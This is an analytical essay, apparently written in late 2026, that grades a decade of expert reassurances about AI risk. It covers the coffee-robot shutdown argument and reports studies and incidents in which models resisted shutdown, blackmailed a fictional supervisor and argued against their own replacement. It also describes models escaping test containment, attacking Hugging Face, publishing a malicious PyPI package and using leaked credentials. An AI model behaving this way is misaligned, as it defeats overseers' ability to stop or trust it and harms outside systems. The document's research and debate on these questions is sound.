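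3. The government can therefore set policy without first deciding whether the fears are justified.

The conclusion follows if the first step is true. Someone who will take the train whatever the weather doesn't need a forecast. But "almost" allows exceptions, and a single inexpensive precaution can be one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million whatever happens and saves $100 million if the fears turn out to be justified. It is worth taking if the chance that they are justified is above 1%, so the government still has to judge that chance.

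One way to test the first step is to look at the powers that governments later wanted, which included making developers report serious incidents, having outsiders audit their models, and ordering a company to halt a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models and allows the European Commission to demand a model's withdrawal.

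Incident reporting mostly supports the council's view. The council praised aviation for sharing data on accidents and near misses, noted that carmakers had no comparable system, and recommended more sharing of safety data in transport. A similar scheme for AI developers would have been useful even if the worst fears were groundless. Audits also support the council's view, because the method it described for outsiders to test a system for bias, feeding it invented cases, is much the same as one auditors can use to look for dangerous abilities. A government that had taken the ordinary risks seriously enough would have built a good part of what it later needed.

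The power to halt a model could be one of the most valuable a government has if fears about AI are justified, but if they are groundless, it lets officials stop useful research for little benefit. The closest power in the report is the US road-safety regulator's authority to recall unsafe vehicles, which applies to products already on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, when no regulator of cars, aircraft or medicines would have had authority. For AI in general, the council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners could not be confident that it was safe and controllable, which left the decision to developers.

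The AI100 panel had also preferred to regulate by industry. Its members agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI had no clear definition and the risks varied so much between uses. That approach suited the specialised systems of 2016, but it suits general-purpose models much less well, since the same model may give medical advice and write software for cyberattacks.

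Bill Hibbard, who had written a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, proposed another policy that depended on the fears. He argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to find and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Few officials would fund that if they expected AI to be about as disruptive as the smartphone. Hibbard complained, a little unfairly, that the council had made this comparison, when it had only reported that many people did. But he was right that the amount of transparency the council asked for depended on how powerful it expected AI to become.

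The council's advice was sensible for 2016, because it covered the near to medium term and there was no model worth halting yet. Broad rules written that year would probably have been about the wrong technology. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, advised the White House against "broad regulatory interventions". MIRI's post about the finished report, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, called the report's recommendations on general AI reasonable. But the council's advice had no expiry date. The council could have tied new powers to its own list of milestones, so that the policy would change when the technology did.

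### What the professional bodies told the White House

MIRI also published extracts from the written submissions. It chose extracts about safety and long-term outcomes, so they are not a representative sample of all 161 submissions, but they show what the field's main professional bodies told officials.

AAAI, the society behind the panel of 2008–09, wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" and blamed the media and prominent people from other fields for the alarm. This was a doubtful description of its own members, because in Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows a few months earlier, most of those who replied doubted that superintelligence would arrive soon, but not that it would eventually arrive.

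In the same submission, however, AAAI called for urgent research into making AI safer and for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It warned that AI could make decisions faster, and on a much larger scale, than people could monitor, and it suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. Thousands of agents now work together for days, so this looks like some of the best advice the White House received. AAAI also wrote that losing control of AI was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. That was less perceptive, because AI can hack its way out of a test, which an autopilot doesn't do.

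The special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, wrote that according to "most experts", superintelligence "is decades away and might never be realized". The forecast is right so far. The group also worried that people who believed the hype would use AI carelessly where it did not belong.

Business groups were more dismissive. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that "AI operates within the parameters that humans permit", which the control incidents of 2026 have shown to be wrong. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that private developers were already thinking carefully about the serious implications of general AI, citing OpenAI as an example. Boeing, by contrast, described general AI in a submission as having "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", a gloomier view than anything in the extracts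 from AAAI or the ACM group.

### The second Stanford report

AI100's next panel published its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in September 2021. The panel still did not expect superintelligent machines to take over the world, according to *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an announcement from Stanford HAI, which hosts the study. But the emphasis had moved from calming fears to describing harms. The panel was concerned about faked images and videos, bots that manipulate public debate, and an "aura of neutrality" that led people to accept biased decisions because a computer had made them. Michael Littman, the computer scientist who chaired the panel, said almost half its members were social scientists.

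These harms were already visible, and many have grown since, but the new emphasis did little to prepare governments for a loss of control. The announcement, made 14 months before ChatGPT's release, says that some systems could now write text that was hard to tell from a person's, but it presents this as progress in language processing. It also describes self-driving cars as "long-promised" and not yet in widespread use, five years after the first panel expected them to become common soon.

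The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Stanford HAI's summary describes AI as having "outrun both expectations and governance", which is hard to reconcile with the first panel's hope that gradual progress would make adapting easier. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that the third panel also claimed for the first time that scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them on more data) was hitting limits. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out ten days later. One proof can't settle whether scaling is hitting limits, but it is a reason for officials to be careful about relying on a slowdown.

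### How many separate opinions were there?

The AAAI panel, AI100, the White House, AAAI's submission and a later national research plan all offered reassurance. Many of the same people and documents were behind them, so their agreement was less independent than it looked from the outside.

At least five members of the 2008–09 AAAI panel had a role in the 2016 Stanford report. Peter Stone chaired the group that wrote it, and Etzioni was a member. Barbara Grosz chaired the seven-person standing committee that chose the report's subject and set the group's task, and Horvitz and Tom Mitchell were members of that committee. By 2021, Stone was chairing the standing committee.

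The White House report had different authors, who drew on a wider range of evidence, including Müller and Bostrom's poll and the Puerto Rico conference. But they also cited the AAAI panel and the Stanford report, and AAAI and Stanford each helped host one of the five workshops. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), a plan drawn up by researchers, describes itself as building on and extending the Stanford study.

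This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but it meant that a mistake in one report was likely to appear in the others. Brooks and Etzioni also appear in this record as individuals, Brooks for his essays and Etzioni for his poll, so a count of the decade's reassurances could easily include each of them twice.

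## Were they right that AI would have no reason to resist its makers?

Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks also argued that even a very capable machine would have no wish to defy the people who built it. If this argument is sound, it holds however early general AI arrives, so it could have been the most valuable reassurance of the decade.

### Intelligence without a will

Etzioni published his version in December 2014 to explain why he did not share Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking's fear of AI. In the essay, which a blog reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he objected that frightening stories about AI assume a smart computer will "create its own goals, and have its own will". According to the extracts in the University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought such stories confused intelligence with autonomy. A calculator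 is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it does not start calculating for its own purposes. Etzioni traced the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant.

Brooks had made a similar point a month earlier about the methods of the day. He wrote on Robohub that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise a cat but gave it no "intent" and no overarching goals. He thought that the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It started on schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture and circled over dirty patches until they were clean. But it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no idea that houses existed, so it could hardly bear anyone ill will.

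Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave the fullest statement of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They defined intelligence as the ability to learn and to use what is learned to reach a goal. The goal itself, they argued, has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection. AI systems never went through that process, so they had no need of a survival instinct, and their intelligence could serve whatever goals people chose.

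Zador and LeCun thought people associate intelligence with domination because humans descend from primates whose intelligence helped them win social rank. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun did see other risks in AI, since they expected armies to use it and workers to lose jobs to it. But they wrote that even if superintelligent robots fought a third world war, "the robots will remain under our command".

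The philosopher Maarten Boudry still defends the argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, where he compares AI development to the domestication of animals. He argues that developers decide which systems "reproduce", and that they choose cooperative and obedient ones. He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who fears that competition between AI companies already amounts to natural selection. Boudry's version is stronger than the one from 2019 because it gives a reason to expect obedience as well as the absence of a survival instinct. But breeders can select only for behaviour they can observe, and AI developers also select heavily for completing tasks.

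### The robot that fetches coffee

In his reply, Stuart Russell accepts everything that Zador and LeCun said about evolution. MIRI's January 2015 post *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes an early version of his argument, that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". This argument, known as instrumental convergence, requires only that a system pursue a goal competently, which is how Zador and LeCun themselves defined intelligence.

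When LeCun shared the 2019 article online, Russell replied in the comments with a toy problem. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person nearby might switch it off. In Russell's version, the robot could switch off the person first. A milder version with invented numbers works the same way.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can disable its off switch, but the time and effort this takes would reduce its reward by 0.01.

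- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
- If it disables the switch, its expected reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

A robot that only maximises expected reward therefore disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death. It does so whenever the reward it expects to lose from a shutdown is greater than the reward it gives up by preventing one, so even a 2% chance of a shutdown would be enough here.

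The result depends on several assumptions. Only coffee counts towards the reward, so the robot loses nothing by defying its owner. The robot knows about the switch and can disable it. It acts on its calculation even when the advantage is tiny, which few people would do. It also treats a shutdown as bad luck, although an owner who reaches for the switch might be doing so because something has gone wrong. Changing the objective, or what the robot believes about its owner, can reverse the result.

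| What the robot maximises | Leaves switch alone | Disables switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| Coffee, minus a penalty of 0.50 for disabling the switch | 0.90 | 0.49 | Leave alone |
| Coffee, plus a payment of 0.95 if someone switches it off | 0.995 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| The owner's benefit, if the owner intervenes only when the errand would do harm worth −2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | Leave alone |

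Each remedy has a weakness. Any penalty above 0.09 protects the switch, but it does not cover other ways of preventing a shutdown that the designer failed to think of. The payment has to fall between 0.90 and 1; above 1, the robot does better by getting itself switched off than by making coffee. The last remedy resembles the one Russell favours, in which a machine stays uncertain about what people want and treats their interventions as information. It works only if the robot believes its owner has good reasons for intervening.

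LeCun's first answer was that the robot's drive to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He is right about a single delivery, since the robot would lose 0.01 and gain nothing by disabling the switch afterward. But many jobs don't end after one task. Suppose the robot has to bring coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good before it delivers. On average, it would deliver about 96 cups if it left the switch alone and 365 if it disabled the switch.

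### The rest of the 2019 exchange

Zador doubted that attacking a person would be the best plan, even for a robot that cared only about coffee. People might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had proved the result for the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador had a good point about violence, but his force field example conceded that a robot could have reason to stop people from switching it off.

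LeCun also argued that goals a system adopts as a means to something else drive behaviour much more weakly than goals built into it. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? The example shows that an intelligent creature need not seek power, but it does not show that engineers will build machines that do not seek it.

The rest of LeCun's answers were mostly about safeguards. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without protective terms. In these comments he was relying on competent people to remove any motive to resist, whereas the article's argument was that machines lacked one because they had never evolved.

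Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point and later summarised the debate. He thought the main question was whether people could make machines' objectives match human values. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio agreed with LeCun that people can shape a machine's objectives much more directly than another person's. But he did not think it was too early to start work on the problem, and he liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

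LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance, and it then carried out its task without pursuing its training objective any further. He was largely right about 2019. But by 2026, AI companies were selling agents that worked towards a goal for hours, because customers wanted them. Etzioni was right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring autonomy, but he didn't allow for developers adding autonomy on purpose.

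### How far the mathematics reaches

Others have tried to turn the coffee example into a general theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. The most important assumption here is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. The coffee robot penalized for disabling its switch violates that assumption, so it behaves differently.

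Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this leaves out the effect of asking the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent that cared about human wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone told it to stop. It could also take the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals, so an action that helps with one may damage the others.

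Another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns agents in situations they never met in training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Because shutting down is only one of many things the agent could do in a new situation, most of those sets favour doing something else. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models do carry lessons over to new situations. He says that someone who has learned not to steal goats will not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes.

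These are good objections to treating resistance as a mathematical certainty, and Thorstad is also right that none of this shows an agent would resist in the middle of causing a catastrophe. But they don't support the motive argument as Zador and LeCun first made it. Thorstad's agents accept shutdown because they care about what people want. An agent doesn't gain that concern by lacking a survival instinct, so its developers have to build it in and check that it works.

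### Models that didn't stop

By 2025 researchers could test the question on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

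Clearer instructions made the models resist shutdown much less often. When the researchers told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers wrote that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

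Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar experiment with its own Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and a smaller one. The team told the models that shutting down took priority over their task and explained how to do it. Resistance disappeared in all three, and it stayed at zero when the team added that a newer model would replace them. All three also complied every time when the team asked for the shutdown only after they had submitted their answers. LeCun had predicted this for a robot that has delivered its coffee, and it suggests that the models had resisted in order to finish the job.

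A better-known experiment is harder to explain that way. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry sometimes did such things. In one variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had been useful to the company, so shutting them down must be a mistake, while others distrusted the emails.

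According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this evaluation. Anthropic wrote new training data in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, refuse to do harm and explain why. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that people can train such behaviour away, but weaker evidence about situations that don't resemble the training stories.

### Judging their own replacements

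In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tried to detect a preference for survival in AI models without asking them about it, since developers train models to deny having one. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company has to decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, but replacing it when it played the new one.

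Of the 23 models, 13 contradicted themselves in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as trivial when playing the new one. The effect was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for argument.

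Instructions mattered here too. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 contradicted itself in 77% of scenarios, but in only 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. In a version that reasons at length before answering, the same instruction lowered the rate from 33% to 3%. That version's rate also fell to 20% when the prompt merely mentioned that this was an evaluation, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on signs that it was being tested.

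A weakness of the test is that the models may have been arguing for whichever system the prompt assigned them, as a lawyer argues for a client, rather than trying to survive. The researchers partly addressed this by also having the models judge as outsiders. The outsiders' verdicts mostly matched those of the new system. The verdicts of the old system, which faced replacement, differed from both. A low score isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. In a second test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to its own replacement, even by models with worse published scores.

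### Requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is the largest and most recent test. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and noted what the model did next. The test covered seven models, 150 software tasks and work sessions, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their real operator.

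Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding problems, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time in each setting. Most models did worse in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment without the signature check. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files the agents had to read, to which the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

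| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

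A high rate isn't always bad, as the last two columns show. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine stop requests it couldn't check, but it obeyed only one of the 32 fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone who asked. An agent that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, so some of what looks like resistance is reasonable caution.

Caution doesn't explain all of the failures. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the reasons that agents gave. A common one was that the task came first, which accounted for 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the dataset. Other agents wrote that they had nearly finished, and Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. Many agents gave no reason and kept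 working. A wish to survive is not among the main categories, though the "other" category could include a few such cases.

The percentages are small, but companies now run many agents. If 10,000 agents received a stop request and 1.4% ignored it, 140 would keep working. An operator can usually also stop the computer an agent is running on, so this would not in itself be a loss of control. However, the test could not detect an agent that discouraged its operator from ever asking it to stop, and it covered only goals that people had assigned, not any that a model might have picked up in training.

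### Were the models only playing a part?

Critics say that such experiments reveal more about the people who design them than about the models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, looks at a test in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to another server to avoid replacement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told an audience that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". On the essay's reading, the chatbot was improvising within a scenario that people had written. The experimenters had instructed it to achieve its goal "at all cost", told it that nothing else mattered, and supplied a company email that explained how it might copy itself.

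Hinton gave the instrumental argument that any agent able to create subgoals will work out that it must survive to do its job. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave like this, and that someone sent to fetch coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks that a system could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it constantly had to maintain. He thinks survival would have to be the system's most basic goal and could not be just a means of completing a task for someone else.

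Mitchell is right about people and about current models. These models often stopped resisting shutdown when they were told more clearly that it took priority, which a machine built only to maximise its success at the task would not do. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but the coffee robot disables the switch without caring about anything. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

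Contrived prompts can't account for all the results either. The requests that Biyani and colleagues inserted were ordinary, and none of the prompts told agents to succeed no matter what. They also had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The sessions with real developers, including the inserted stop request, scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.81 for genuine transcripts of models at work. So these trials looked about as realistic as real use, and agents still failed to stop in 1.4% of them. Outside any test, an internal OpenAI model that learned it would be shut down considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report.

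Conflicting instructions are the best explanation of the maths experiment. The models were told both to finish the problems and to shut down, and in its written reasoning Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. The DeepMind team concluded that the danger came more from accidents than from machines pursuing their own goals. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about human control. To prevent the behaviour, developers have to foresee each conflict and specify in advance which instruction takes priority, which is difficult because real work involves many conflicts that nobody foresaw.

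Language models may also have acquired something like a survival instinct from the human writing they learn from, because the people who wrote it were afraid of death. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found models acting to protect other models from shutdown, and suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more direct route. Its experimenters trained models on examples in which an AI argues against its own shutdown because the accumulated context and unfinished work would be lost. When tested in 36 new conversations, the models made similar arguments, which they had learned through training rather than natural selection.

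### Grading the claims

The motive argument runs together several claims that deserve different grades.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI has no survival instinct from evolution (Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Right |
| Deep learning gives a machine no intent or goals (Brooks, 2014) | Right in 2014; after that it depends on what counts as a goal |
| AI will not start acting for its own purposes (Etzioni, 2014) | Right so far, read narrowly |
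| AI will therefore show no resisting behaviour (implied by all of them) | Wrong |
| People will therefore stay in command (Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Right so far, but for other reasons |

Read narrowly, Etzioni's claim is that a machine will not resist people for ends of its own. Most recorded resistance served an assigned task, as did the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The blackmail experiment in which models had no stated goal fits his claim least well, although the company was fictional and the models' reasons were muddled.

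Nobody wrote the fourth claim in quite those words, but the reassurance depends on it. If a system without a survival instinct can still refuse to stop, its owner learns very little from knowing that it lacks one. Brooks and Etzioni gave a good answer to people who feared malice, but Russell had said explicitly that malice was not his concern.

The evidence for Russell's own claim is also mixed. If capable systems resist shutdown because they are capable, the best models should resist most. Schlatter and colleagues found roughly that in 2025, but in the 2026 trials with a signature check, two of the strongest models were the most compliant. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, the later result suggests that training can outweigh the incentive to resist, at least in models of this ability on tasks of this kind. Russell set no threshold for "sufficiently capable", so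 results from current models can't refute his prediction.

People remain in command of AI in the sense that nobody has permanently lost control of a system. This is partly because developers trained models to accept shutdown and could cut the power when training failed. But Zador and LeCun claimed that people would remain in command "even in the worst case", which includes machines far more capable than any in these tests. The fact that such a machine did not evolve would not help people switch it off.

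## Were they right that developers would see trouble coming and keep it in hand?

When Stuart Russell pressed Yann LeCun about the coffee robot in 2019, LeCun mostly answered that competent engineers would prevent the problem. This safeguards argument is a claim about how developers behave, and it doesn't depend on machines' goals or on when general AI arrives. Developers' behaviour became much easier to judge in 2026, when AI companies had real failures to deal with and published detailed accounts of several.

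### What developers were supposed to do

Eric Horvitz made the best-known version of this argument in January 2015. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* reported that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, because they would be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". But he also wrote, in a blog post quoted in The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*, that people would need to "remain vigilant" and that systems in high-stakes areas had to behave safely "even when they encounter unforeseen situations".

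He went further in an essay with Tom Dietterich, then the president of AAAI. They thought doomsday scenarios belonged mostly to science fiction, but they asked governments and charities to pay for research on programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally. They also wrote that nobody should put AI in control of a potentially dangerous system without strong assurance that it would behave safely. Horvitz's confidence therefore depended on people doing this research and taking this precaution.

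Other people were just as confident but left out the condition. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, answered Musk and Hawking by asking "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that people would then turn the computers off. Michael Shermer, publisher of *Skeptic*, repeated this with approval in his March 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He also argued that AI had developed more slowly than people had predicted, which left "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems".

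Shermer also quoted Alan Winfield, an engineering professor, on how much would have to go wrong first. People would have to build human-level AI, which would have to understand itself, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources. Then people would have to fail to pull the plug. Any of these steps might not happen, but that is reassuring only if every serious problem requires all of them, and the attack on Hugging Face happened without most of them.

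In a 2016 interview that MIRI quotes, Barack Obama said it was somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If general intelligence took three to five decades to arrive, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

LeCun compared the worry to a fear that carmakers would forget to fit brakes. He expected some mistakes, as with early airliners that lost their wings, but he thought developers could change a machine's objectives whenever it behaved badly. If that failed, he said, they could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and with similar computing power the second would win "every time". He cited Facebook, his employer, as an example of successful correction because it had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier.

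Russell thought the same example proved his point, since a platform that reached billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. The two men agreed about what Facebook had done but disagreed about whether fixing a fault after it has done harm is good enough. Yoshua Bengio worried that this approach would become less adequate as systems grew more powerful, because their mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

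In a 2016 submission to the White House that MIRI excerpted, the OpenAI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote that public funding could help researchers align AI with its users' values early, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Oren Etzioni proposed four warning signs, which he called "canaries in the coal mines of AI". He wrote that if a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical blog post, reproduces the article.

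| Warning sign | What Etzioni asked for | Had it appeared by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic formulation of learning problems | A program that frames its own learning problem, then collects and labels the data | Partly |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | Arguably |
| AI doctors | A doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks and unexpected cases | Unclear |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes, by about early 2023 |

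The conversation test was the clearest case. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, and Alexa did not know. Within three years, ChatGPT could discuss far harder subjects. In October 2020, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said that no canary had fallen yet. He suggested a tougher test, in which a program would take the full SAT, the American college entrance test, including the essays, before any small talk. The models of 2026 would have little trouble with the essays or the mathematics.

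Etzioni found the first canary the most interesting. He said that people did everything in machine learning except the "last mile", so calling it learning was like saying that baby penguins fish when their parents feed them. By 2026 AI was doing much more of the work, although people usually still chose the problems.

Waymo's taxis arguably meet the standard for self-driving cars, except that they have remote helpers. The evidence is weakest for AI doctors. General models can question a patient and discuss a diagnosis, but no system has clearly shown the competence across the whole job that Etzioni wanted.

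The response he expected came slowly. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers revised their forecasts and the European Union passed its AI Act. But OpenAI did not announce its central off switch for research models until November 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops models if the system itself fails. OpenAI had other ways to stop a model before then, but they were unreliable. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed in September.

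*Response to Oren Etzioni* had already objected that a sign that human-level AI is close can't also promise plenty of time to prepare. It compared waiting for such a sign to refusing to fund a public health agency until the first local outbreak. Under the loose definition of general AI, developers had more than three years between the first clear warning and its arrival, which might have been enough time for an off switch. Events since the objection suggest a slightly different problem: developers were also competing to build better models during those years, and nobody had agreed what the warning obliged them to do.

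Etzioni's signs were also poorly matched to the danger. Most were about doing human jobs, and none were about finding weaknesses in software, the ability that turned out to cause trouble. *Artificial Canaries*, a later book chapter, took up the idea and proposed a prototype method for choosing warning signs. Its examples cover threats to democracy as well as progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

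One warning sign did work roughly as Etzioni hoped. OpenAI had set a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. This sign measured a dangerous ability directly, and the company had attached a policy to it in advance. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the threshold, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, however, other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face.

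### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed that attack on 21 July. The company had been running its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within two days of starting, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,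 the company that supplied the tests.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It built a malicious software package and tried to publish it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

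The other models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. It recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. Anthropic found this incident later than the others.

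Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that account in its fuller assessment in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

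The company now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. Even the research model's good behaviour may have been luck, because it continued its attack in most reruns.

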